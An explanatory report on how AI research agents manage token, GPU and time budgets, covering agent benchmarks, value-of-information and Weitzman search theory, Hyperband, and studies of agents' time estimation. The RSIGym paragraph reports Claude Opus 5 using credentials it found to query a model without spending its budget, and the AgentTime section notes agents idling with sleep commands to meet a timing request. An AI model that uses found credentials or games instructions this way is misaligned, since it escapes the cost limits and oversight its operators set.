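# How AI research agents manage compute and time: budgeting, stopping and changing direction

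## What an agent has to budget and decide

An AI research agent is a language model that carries out a research task by writing code, launching jobs on a computer, reading the results and deciding what to do next, often for hours or days without a person stepping in. Machine learning suits such agents because a computer can both run the experiments and grade them. Whoever sets the task limits the money, processor time and hours the agent can use. Within those limits, the agent can choose whether to train one model for eight hours or eight models for an hour each, and whether to check a surprising result or trust it. In many set-ups it can also decide when to stop.

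*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents can train small language models, divides an agent into the model that does the reasoning and the scaffold, the software around it. The scaffold shows the model the task and the history so far, extracts the commands from the model's reply, runs them, adds the output to the history and repeats. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% on PostTrainBench in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. The models it had to improve scored 7.5% before any training. A habit such as quitting early therefore belongs to the model and scaffold together, and a different scaffold may change it.

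### One ten-hour run

In this example, whose numbers are invented, an agent has ten hours and one GPU, a processor used to train neural networks, to raise a small language model's score on school mathematics problems. The model can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions. The agent reads the instructions, checks the clock and tests the model before training, which gives a baseline score of 20%. It then finds 20,000 worked solutions on the web, writes a training script and starts a first job. It expects the job to take one hour, but the job takes two, and the trained model scores 48%.

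Over the next five and a half hours the agent tries a lower learning rate (50%), a different mixture of data (47%), and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards the right answers. After ninety minutes the reinforcement learning job has reached only 44%, so the agent stops it. Less than two hours remain, too little for another full job, so the agent trains the 50% model for one more hour, gets 53% and submits it. A grader scores the submission on problems the agent has never seen.

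A run is the whole session, from first instruction to submission, and an experiment is a single training or evaluation job within it. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines such things as the order of a model's training examples, so the same experiment with another seed gives a slightly different score. Researchers also use "seed" to mean an independent repetition of an entire run. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark built from published machine-learning papers with the papers' own methods removed, reports three "seeds" per task in this sense. An agent can repeat an experiment within its own budget, but repeating the entire run requires a new budget.

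Real runs look much like the imagined one. PostTrainBench gives each agent ten hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, with no starter code or training data, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) kept the same limits for a newer set of models. Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one such run, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Google model better at writing Python functions. The agent tested the untouched model on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then launched a training job of two passes through 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the job was 38% complete, with an estimated nine hours remaining, so it would have taken almost fifteen hours in total. A timeout killed it. With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the job to one pass through 20,000 examples, which produced a model that solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last job, begun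 with 48 minutes left, made two passes through 30,000 examples, three times as much training, and raised the score to 37.3%.

Some projects run much longer than ten hours. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) worked for about ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours over roughly 150 jobs. Its typical experiment took only about two and a half hours, so it faced the same sort of choice repeatedly.

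### Three budgets

The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write. A token is a word or a piece of one, and since providers charge by the token, the limit is often set in dollars. Every log the agent reads and every plan it writes draws on this budget. Planning leaves fewer tokens for trying things, but it can be worthwhile. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), a system that puts unusual effort into choosing its research directions, the component that reflects on progress used between 21% and 37% of a run's tokens. With a million tokens per task, PrimeScientist made 112 research attempts across six tasks, compared with 158 for a rival system, and its results were comparable or better.

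The compute budget limits processor time for experiments, usually in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Set-ups differ in whether idle time counts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, allows 40 hours on an H100 and counts only the time when the GPU is busy, so an agent that thinks for an hour while the GPU idles does not use up any of its budget. PostTrainBench limits only clock time, so the same hour of thinking leaves the agent one hour less to use the GPU.

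*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent $500 to spend on training, generating data and running the model it is trying to improve. When the money runs out, the platform halts even a training job in progress. The agent's own tokens are billed separately, which let one agent get answers from a model without drawing on its budget. Claude Opus 5 came across the credentials for its own model, checked that requests sent through them left its $500 balance unchanged, and had received 15 answers this way by the time Meng and colleagues stopped the run.

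The wall-clock budget limits elapsed time, including the time an agent spends training, thinking or waiting. Thinking can take a large part of it. Across the twelve runs in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where each experiment was a cheap simulation, the research agent's reading, editing and planning took 25.6 of 62.2 hours, and its tokens were the largest cost. The Opus 4.5 run, by contrast, used $4.62 of tokens, and its GPU cost five or six times as much at the rental price that Rank and colleagues assume.

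An agent can run out of time, GPU compute or money for tokens while it still has the other two. On TasteVal, which allows 120 hours of elapsed time, an agent that kept the GPU busy from the start would use up its compute with two thirds of the time left. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 for tokens and separate credit for GPUs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent the $3,000 in just over two days and could not use the nearly 100 hours that remained. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same question and limits, submitted its final draft two hours before the deadline with 59% of its token money unspent.

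Which limit constrains an agent also depends partly on the task. ResearchGym allows $10 of tokens and 12 hours per run. The main part of a task on matching images with text used $9.66 on average, while the main part of a reinforcement learning task used $1.62.

How to weigh an agent's resources against each other depends on which ones the person paying is short of. *EverMine* (2026) tracks six separate limits on agents that search for trading signals and does not convert between them. In results from RSIGym, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent $1,096 and took 39 hours in total across five benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra spent $1,343 and took 19 hours. DeepSeek's overall result was slightly better, but for someone with a deadline, Astra may still have managed its resources better.

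### The decisions inside a run

The imagined run contains six kinds of decision, most of which come up more than once.

1. How long will the next step take? The agent expected one hour and needed two, and everything it planned for later had to fit into what was left.
2. What should it try first? Early experiments get the most time for follow-up. An idea that waits until the ninth hour gets one attempt, however good it is.
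3. How large should a test be? This covers the amount of training data and the number of problems used for scoring. On 20 problems, a single lucky answer moves the score by five points; on 150 it moves it by two thirds of a point, but the evaluation takes longer.
4. Should it repeat the experiment? The lower learning rate gave 50% against 48%. A second seed might have reversed the order, and would have cost another two hours.
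5. When should it drop an approach? At ninety minutes the reinforcement learning job was behind. It may have been a bad idea, or a good one that starts slowly.
6. When should it submit? The agent could have handed in its 48% model before the third hour was out.

These decisions affect one another. Opus 4.5's first job was too large and too long, which left no room to repeat anything. Garikaparthi and colleagues read the logs of more than 35 runs and found mistakes in nearly all of these decisions. Agents launched expensive jobs before checking that the code was correct, kept patching the first approach that ran at all, changed several things at once, which made comparisons meaningless, and did not reserve time for the final grading.

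A test's rules determine which of an agent's decisions researchers can observe. TasteVal doesn't let agents finish until they have used up a budget, so it doesn't show when they would have chosen to submit. RSIGym lets agents choose when to submit, and agents with the same allocation used between 6.5% (GPT-6 Sol) and 83.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) of it.

### What the final score leaves out

Many benchmarks with a time limit grade only what the agent hands in. This grade, called an outcome score, can be the same for agents that worked very differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents get the same ten-hour task. The first reaches 70% after two hours and quits. The second spends nine hours on an approach that never gets past 58%, then pivots, meaning it switches to a different approach instead of adjusting the current one again. The new approach reaches 70% in the final hour.

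Both agents score 70%. The first found a good approach quickly but left eight hours unused, when it might have improved its result. The second used all its time and was very slow to give up on an earlier approach. They need nearly opposite advice. Telling them to keep working until time runs out might improve the first agent's score but would do nothing for the second's. The tie also depends on the time limit. With a five-hour limit, the first agent wins by at least 12 points. With a twenty-hour limit, the first still stops at 70%, and the second probably wins because it has ten more hours to work on an approach that has just gained 12 points in one hour.

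Jaffe and Sherburn's measure would separate the two agents by comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same score. Reaching it with half the compute counts as twice the skill, so the first agent, which needed two hours of GPU time to the second's ten, would count as five times as skilled. This ratio reflects the dead end but not the eight unused hours, so a fuller grade would also have to assess the agents' decisions.

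The choice of measure also affects how fast real models appear to be improving. On TasteVal, the leading models' compute efficiency relative to human experts has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because when progress flattens late in a run, a small gain in final score corresponds to a large saving in compute.

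### What depends on it

Cost is one reason to budget an agent's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each working day of human labour. These figures exclude the GPUs that run the experiments, and OpenAI expects that compute may hold research back more as other bottlenecks ease. Agents are still cheap compared with people. A TasteVal run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while a human expert's attempt cost $9,123. At those prices, an agent can waste a good deal and still be cheaper, as long as GPUs are not scarce.

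The other reason is forecasting, because many predictions of very fast AI progress depend on agents taking over AI research. If compute for experiments is limited, an agent that chooses better experiments has the same effect as more GPUs. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into a published forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. This raised the estimated chance that improving research judgement alone sets off self-accelerating progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for AI far beyond human ability from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because the trend comes from one-GPU tasks with quick, clean scores and may not carry over to the far larger experiments of a frontier laboratory.

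Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers whose questions they had worked on rejected both papers, and poor awareness of time and money was one of five recurring faults. There were only two papers, and the models were older than Opus 5.5. The tasks were also of a different kind, because the agents had no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended in this way and how much consists of improving a predefined score.

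## What a sensible use of a budget would be

Decision theory and statistics offer several standards for judging whether an agent used its budget well. Some are principles that apply almost everywhere, such as ignoring compute and time already used, and others are exact rules proved optimal for a simplified problem. Most of these simplifications don't hold in research, so the rules work better as reference points than as a way to score agents.

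### What an experiment is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker has the information first. *The Value of Information in War*, an introduction to the idea, credits Stanford professor Ronald Howard with inventing the theory in 1966.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has time for one last training job and must choose between two recipes. Recipe P reliably scores 60%, while recipe Q is equally likely to score 70% or 45%, an average of 57.5%. Without more information, the agent should choose P. But a short pilot run could show which score Q would get. The agent would then use Q if it would score 70% and P otherwise, for an average of 65%. That is 5 points better than choosing P immediately, so the agent should run the pilot if the time it takes would lower the final job's score by less than 5 points.

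In symbols, where a is the choice, s the result of the experiment and u the payoff:

value of information = E[max over a of E(u | a, s)] − max over a of E(u | a)

The first term is the average payoff when the agent chooses after seeing the result, and the second is the payoff from the best choice it could make now.

Real pilots are sometimes wrong. If this one is wrong one time in five, Q's expected score after a good result is 65%, and the pilot's value falls to 2.5 points. If it is wrong two times in five, Q's expected score after a good result is 60%, the same as P's, and the pilot is worth nothing. Even a perfect pilot is worth nothing if Q's two possible scores are 58% and 45%, because the agent would train P whatever the result. An agent that is writing a paper also has to decide what to claim, so an experiment can be useful to it without changing which model it trains.

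These payoffs and costs all lie in the future. Time and money already spent are sunk costs, which the agent cannot recover, so they should not affect the choice. Suppose an agent has put five hours into a job that needs two more to reach 55%, and a different job would reach 58% in the same two hours. The agent should switch, even though the five hours then produce nothing. The work done in those hours still matters, because finishing a half-trained model takes less time than starting again, and the results so far are evidence about how the job will end. If the alternative needed four hours and only three remained, the agent should finish the first job.

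### Weitzman's rule for what to try first

An agent with several ideas also has to decide what order to try them in. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem using closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and the searcher knows the cost of opening it and the odds of each possible reward. The searcher opens one box at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found.

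Weitzman's solution gives each box a single number, its reservation value z (Weitzman's term is "reservation price"). For a box with cost c and uncertain payoff x, z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

To see what this means, imagine that the searcher already holds a sure reward of z. Opening the box helps only if x turns out to be larger than z, and the right-hand side is the average size of that improvement. At the reservation value the improvement exactly pays for the cost. Someone holding less than z should open the box, and someone holding more should leave it closed. The optimal strategy is to open boxes in order of z, highest first, and to stop when the best reward in hand is at least as large as the highest z among the closed boxes. (Weitzman's full version also discounts rewards that take time to arrive.)

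Suppose two options each take 1 unit of budget to try, and rewards are measured in the same units. A yields 10 with probability 0.2, B yields 4 with probability 0.9, and each otherwise yields nothing. For an option that takes c to try and yields R with probability p or else nothing, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), so the reservation value is z = R − c/p. This is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5 for A and 4 − 1/0.9 ≈ 2.89 for B. The rule is therefore to try A first, even though B alone has a higher expected net reward (2.6, against 1 for A).

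- **A first.** The agent pays 1. With probability 0.2 it gets 10 and stops, since 10 is more than 2.89. Otherwise it tries B, which is worth 2.6. The total is −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.08.
- **B first.** The agent pays 1. With probability 0.9 it gets 4, which is less than 5, so it goes on to A and ends with 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4.2 on average. With probability 0.1 it gets nothing and tries A, which is worth 1. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.88.

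Both orders yield the same rewards, worth 4.88 on average, but starting with A saves 0.2 because the agent can then skip B one time in five. An agent that starts with B always ends up trying A too.

Weitzman's own example is a research department choosing which of two technologies to develop first. Alpha costs less, takes less time, has the higher average payoff and carries less risk. Omega usually fails but occasionally pays more than twice as much as alpha ever could. Developing omega first is still better, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for alpha first. The wrong order lowers the expected value only slightly in both examples, so a poor ordering may be a smaller fault in an agent than never trying one of the options.

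Of a box's possible payoffs, only those above z affect its reservation value, since the searcher can always fall back on something better if the box disappoints. This is why Weitzman recommends unlikely ideas with large payoffs as early candidates. When every success is worth the same amount, the rule is to try whatever has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Past spending doesn't affect the optimal choice, which depends only on which boxes are still closed and the best reward so far.

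### Priced and granted budgets

Weitzman subtracts every cost from the final reward, as if the searcher could keep whatever they did not spend. Many agents are instead given a budget that expires at the end of the run. An agent that leaves four of its ten hours unused on PostTrainBench cannot carry them over to another task, and finishing early does not improve its score.

The two kinds of budget need different stopping rules. An agent that has already got 4 from B can expect trying A to add 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If A cost 1.5 instead of 1, an agent with a priced budget should stop. An agent with a granted budget should still try A, because the 1.5 has no other use.

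*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal under a granted budget as maximising the expected score of the best candidate found before the money runs out. Because cost is only a limit in this goal and the best score so far can never fall, stopping early gains nothing. This holds only if the agent saves a copy of its best result that later work cannot overwrite and leaves enough time to submit it. The agent also needs to know which result is best, which is harder when scores are noisy.

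Even when there is no reason to leave budget unspent, an agent should still keep the budget used by each step low, because a step that uses a lot leaves less for others. Zhang and colleagues prove how much an agent can lose by ignoring this. In their example, every step improves the score by the same amount, but steps in one of K directions use little budget and steps in the others use κ times as much. In the worst case, a method that ignores this difference achieves only about 1/K + 1/κ of what is possible. With ten directions, nine of which use ten times as much budget per step as the tenth, that is 20%. A method that tries each direction once and then follows the one with the highest gain per unit of budget gets close to the maximum when the budget is large.

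A granted budget can also reverse Weitzman's order. Suppose an agent has two units of compute that will expire, and can choose among A, B and a copy of B with the same odds. If it tries A and then B, its expected result is 4.88. If it starts with B, its second choice can depend on the result. Nine times in ten B yields 4, and the agent can use its second unit on A. Otherwise it tries the copy of B. The expected result is 0.9 × 5.2 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 5.04. Weitzman points out that the rule can fail when the searcher can open only some of the boxes, and that a binding time limit favours less risky options.

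Many real budgets combine resources that are already paid for with resources that are charged as they are used. For example, someone might give an agent ten hours on a GPU they have already rented, but pay for its tokens as it uses them. An agent that is told only the limits can't tell which resources are already paid for. GPT-6 Sol used 6.5% of its allocation on RSIGym, which would be thrifty if the person paying wanted the rest back, but wasteful if the rest expired.

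### Successive halving and Hyperband

In Weitzman's model, opening a box costs a fixed amount and reveals everything inside, but a training job reveals its quality gradually, so an agent can check partial results and stop the job early. Weitzman left this kind of "pay-as-you-go research" out of the model. Successive halving is a simple method that uses these partial results.

Successive halving comes from work on a problem in which a player has to find the best of several slot machines with random payouts. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) gives one method for a player who wants a certain level of confidence in the answer and another, successive halving, for a player with a fixed number of pulls. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applies successive halving to training jobs,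 where a "pull" is a little more training.

1. Start many trials and give each the same small amount of compute.
2. Score them all and drop the worst half.
3. Divide the next share of compute equally among the survivors, so that each gets more than before.
4. Repeat until one trial is left.

In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, this method typically matched the accuracy of standard methods about ten times faster. They chose a fixed budget because no method could guarantee, at a set confidence level, that it had found the best training job. Nobody knows in advance how quickly a job will converge, so one that looks bad may still turn out to be the best.

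Successive halving leaves the user to decide how many trials to start. With a fixed budget, starting more trials means less compute for each before the first cut. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. The table shows the paper's example, in which each cut keeps about a third of the trials instead of half. An entry of "27 × 3" means 27 trials, each trained for three passes through the data.

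| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 81 × 1 | 27 × 3 | 9 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 |
| Aggressive | 27 × 3 | 9 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 | |
| Middle | 9 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 | | |
| Cautious | 6 × 27 | 2 × 81 | | | |
| No early stopping | 5 × 81 | | | | |

The most aggressive schedule uses 81 passes per round, or 405 in total if every trial restarts from scratch each round. The last schedule also uses 405 passes, but trains five trials in full. An agent can therefore use the same compute to look briefly at 81 ideas or thoroughly at five.

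When Li and colleagues used these schedules to tune a small network that reads handwritten digits, the second one did best and Hyperband came close. On three larger image tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than training random settings in full. The most aggressive schedule alone did even better on two of them, so hedging is less efficient when early results are reliable. *DEHB* (2021) builds on Hyperband to address a different weakness, which is that Hyperband picks its trials at random without using the results of earlier ones. A research agent should be able to do better, because it can read those results and reason about them.

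### How a slow starter gets dropped

Early stopping can discard the best trial if that trial improves slowly. Suppose one of the 81 trials in the most aggressive schedule has a very low learning rate. After one pass its error is 60% and it ranks 41st. The first cut keeps only the top 27 trials, so it drops this one. With the full 81 passes, the trial would have reached an error of 5%, compared with 8% for the eventual winner. If the first cut had come after nine passes, the slow trial might have been in the top third by then and survived.

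Jamieson and Talwalkar show that an early comparison of two trials is sure to be right once each trial's error is within half the final gap of its own final value. The final gap here is 3 points, so each error has to be within 1.5 points of its final value. Trials that finish close together therefore need more training before they can be compared safely, although choosing the wrong one also makes less difference to the final result.

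Hyperband's more cautious schedules give trials a longer first test, so a slow starter is more likely to survive. However, these schedules also start fewer trials, so they are less likely to include a slow starter at all. Each schedule draws new trials at random and doesn't resume those that another schedule dropped.

Some methods do start slowly and finish ahead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Their error curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a ranking taken partway through could differ from the final one. The optimizer Muon led in shorter training runs, but two others, Kron and Soap, overtook it when the ratio of training data to model size reached eight times a standard value.

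In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how the error of a range of standard learning methods changes with the amount of training data. About 14% of the curves were irregular, meaning that the error rose at some point or that improvement did not slow down steadily. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for small neural networks, though rescaling the input data removed most of the networks' irregularities. They then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. It almost always picked the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves often crossed.

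In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied systems closer to research agents, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score on a mathematical problem. They tested four models on three problems, and for each of the 12 combinations compared the ranking of the runs partway through with the final ranking. The correlation was between 0 and 0.47 after 10% of a run, and above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 cases at the halfway point.

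Gupta and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate different ways of spending a budget equal to five full runs. Stopping some runs early raised the score slightly on average. The best schedule started 12 runs and cut them to five, two and one at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks. It averaged 85.75%, against 84.54% for five runs completed without cuts. A harsher schedule, which cut 17 runs to one at the quarter mark, averaged 84.87%. On a geometry problem with one of the smaller models, the harsher schedule scored 45%, against 51% without cuts.

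### Where research breaks the assumptions

Weitzman assumes that the searcher knows the odds for every box, but an agent considering a new training objective can only guess them. In *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) showed that reservation values are still optimal for a searcher who learns the odds along the way, under a large class of learning rules. Data from past searches can also stand in for known odds, but this takes a lot of it. One result in the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a sample size large enough to come within a chosen margin of the best possible outcome. That size grows roughly with the cube of the number of boxes, and halving the margin multiplies it by eight. An agent might find that much data on learning rates, but not on an idea nobody has tried.

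The rule also treats the boxes as unrelated, while research ideas often succeed or fail together. If reinforcement learning fails because the model almost never finds a right answer to learn from, most variants of it will probably fail too. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should open a box earlier if its contents give information about others, but saw no simple rule for how much earlier. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) extends reservation values to related boxes by updating the odds after each box is opened. Its method guarantees only a result within a fixed multiple of a benchmark. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the searcher knows the odds only from samples and there are many boxes, no efficient method can guarantee to come close to the best fully adaptive strategy.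 It would therefore be unfair to mark an agent down for falling short of that strategy.

Weitzman's searcher keeps one reward and discards the rest, but research results can often be combined. A better learning rate and a better data mixture may each add two points, and using both may add four. The second improvement is worth finding even after the first has been found, and even if it would not beat the first on its own. A searcher who strictly followed Weitzman's stopping rule could therefore stop with several useful improvements untested.

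New options also appear as the work proceeds. In the imagined ten-hour run, the agent might think of a better data mixture only after reading its first model's wrong answers. Weitzman's stopping rule compares the best result so far with a complete list of the remaining options. An agent never has a complete list, because it can always use more tokens to read its logs and look for another idea. Having tried everything on its list is therefore not enough reason for an agent to stop, particularly if it has hours left in a granted budget.

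## Judging how long work takes

To plan its remaining time, an agent needs estimates of how much time has passed and how long its next step will take. A language model has no internal clock. It generates text one token at a time, at a speed that depends on hardware and network delays, and the text doesn't show how fast it was generated. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer GPU.

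An agent therefore has to infer the time. It can run a command that prints the time, or read the times that other programs leave in its transcript, such as a file's date or a report that tests finished in 2.34 seconds. The amount of text is a rougher guide. The models tested in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) could link the length of a conversation to how long it took. An agent that trains models can't rely on text length, because a one-line command may start a job that runs for hours.

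Without such clues, models guess badly. Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical prediction was six times too high, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models came closer on average, but their predictions were unrelated to the actual times. In a test of 11 pairs of tasks, chosen because the harder-sounding task finished sooner, GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two, presumably because it judged by how hard the tasks sounded. The other three models did about as well as chance. On six longer tasks with tools, predictions were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

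### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents that could check a clock. It measured how well they could work for a requested time, forecast how long a task would take, and estimate afterwards how long it took. The 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from multiple-choice science questions to training a language model. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

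For the first skill, the researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and told the agent to work on the task for a full N minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times, with a different requested time for each run, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest requested time was 60 hours. A hidden cutoff stopped runs that reached twice the task's longest requested time, but agents could otherwise run over or finish early. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

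| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 0.24 |

A typical miss of 2× would mean that runs usually lasted half or double the requested time. The slope shows how much an agent's working time changes with the time requested for the same task. If the requested time is multiplied by k, the working time is multiplied by about k^slope, so a slope of 1 means the two grow in proportion and a slope of 0 means the request has no effect.

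Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes when asked to work for 10, and is then asked to work for 160. It would work for about 19 minutes with Fable's slope, 50 with Sol's and 121 with Astra's. On one of the science questions, when asked to work for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, Fable took 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 minutes, while Astra took 1.4, 5.1 and 20.2.

Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, so it runs over when asked to work for a short time and stops early when asked to work for a long time. At the longest duration requested for each task, it stopped early in 89% of cases, typically after about 30% of the requested time. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns at the shortest durations, where being on time can mean finishing within four seconds of the target.

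Fable responds much better on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope is 0.77 on five benchmarks of this kind, which include PostTrainBench and supply 31 of the 222 tasks, compared with 0.16 on the other 13. An agent with a high slope can still miss the requested time. On one algorithm-design problem, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the requests were 10, 40 and 150 minutes. Its working time grew roughly in proportion to the requested time but never exceeded 41% of it.

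The gap between Fable and Astra comes mostly from the models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's scaffold on 34 tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. Astra's slope fell from 0.92 to 0.78 and Fable's rose from 0.07 to 0.23, which left Astra far ahead in both scaffolds. Astra's share of on-time runs fell further, from 61% to 27%. The swapped runs went through an outside service, which may explain part of that drop. Astra in Codex was on time in 7 of 20 runs through the service and in 12 of the same 20 without it.

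In both scaffolds, Fable tended to think first and start counting time only when it checked the clock. When asked to take 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after fifteen minutes.

### What the agents did with the time

An agent can finish its work early and still end on time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time runs in which Astra worked on tasks other than closed-book questions. In 11 of them, Astra was still changing its result near the end or running a job it needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14 it appeared to have finished and ran a sleep command to use up the time. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 on-time runs, while Fable was working in all 4 of its on-time runs. Most of these tasks have a definite end, so an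 agent that has finished early can't both follow the timing instruction and do something useful. Waiting would be harder to justify on an open-ended research task.

Asking agents to work for longer seldom improved the result. The longest requested time for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same for nearly two thirds of tasks and higher for only 23% to 25%. For Astra, 23% of scores rose and 13% fell. Extra time should rarely make a result worse, so the falls suggest that some of the rises were also luck. Many tasks also had little room for improvement. For example, Astra answered 96% of one set of science questions correctly across all three requested times. Time did seem to matter on one computer-use task, where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

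These results are limited evidence about research agents. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so a change on any single task could be ordinary variation between runs. All requests used the same wording, and only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. Repeating the experiments would have been expensive, since they already cost about $93,000 at list prices.

### Forecasting and looking back

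Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked each agent how long it would take to complete each task, then timed it in a separate session with no requested duration. Sol overestimated the time for 83% of tasks, Astra for 66% and Fable for 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median runtime was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

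Astra was the best of the three at stopping on time, but its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. An agent can stop on time just by checking a clock, but to forecast how long work will take, it needs some idea of the work ahead. Sol's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8, mostly because it consistently overestimated by about three times. Dividing its forecasts by three would therefore make them much more accurate. A similar correction would help Astra little, because its forecasts were only 1.4 times too high on average but varied widely.

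An average can also make a forecaster look better than it is. In an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents had to rebuild programs from their documentation and compiled versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast around an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of how long the work took. Opus 4.8 appeared well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes. In a follow-up, newer models did not consistently make smaller errors when they could read the documentation or try the program before forecasting.

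A forecast for a whole task depends partly on when the agent decides it has finished. If an agent expects to need an hour and quits after twenty minutes with work left to do, its forecast is three times the actual time, but the real fault may be that it quit. A training job's running time doesn't depend on such a decision, and underestimating it can have serious consequences, as it did in Opus 4.5's PostTrainBench run. BAGEN, another benchmark, tests the related skill of estimating how much more budget a task will need.

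Agents are much better at judging how long a finished run took, as long as they can see timestamps or other time cues. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by only 7% when it had its full transcript. Without the time cues, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. Much of this error came from short science questions. On the other tasks, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Removing the time cues also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, and that loss may have contributed to the errors. Still, an agent whose scaffold shortens old parts of the transcript to save space could misjudge how much time has passed unless it can check a clock.

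### Showing the agent what is left

A scaffold can let the agent look up its remaining budget or send it the figure automatically. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared the two methods on 29 past machine-learning contests, with 24 hours for each run. The agent used the open model GLM 5.2 and could call a tool that reported the remaining time and the state of the hardware. On average, its submissions beat 69.3% of human entrants, and 59.4% of its runs earned a medal.

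When the scaffold also sent automatic messages at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time, the agent beat only 63.9% of entrants and its medal rate fell to 48.9%. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that unexpected messages may distract the agent. In a 12-hour test on 14 contests, adding messages about idle processors lowered the results further. *ChronoState* (2026) supplies elapsed time through a hidden channel instead of visible text. This might avoid the distraction, but the paper tests isolated decisions, not full agent runs.

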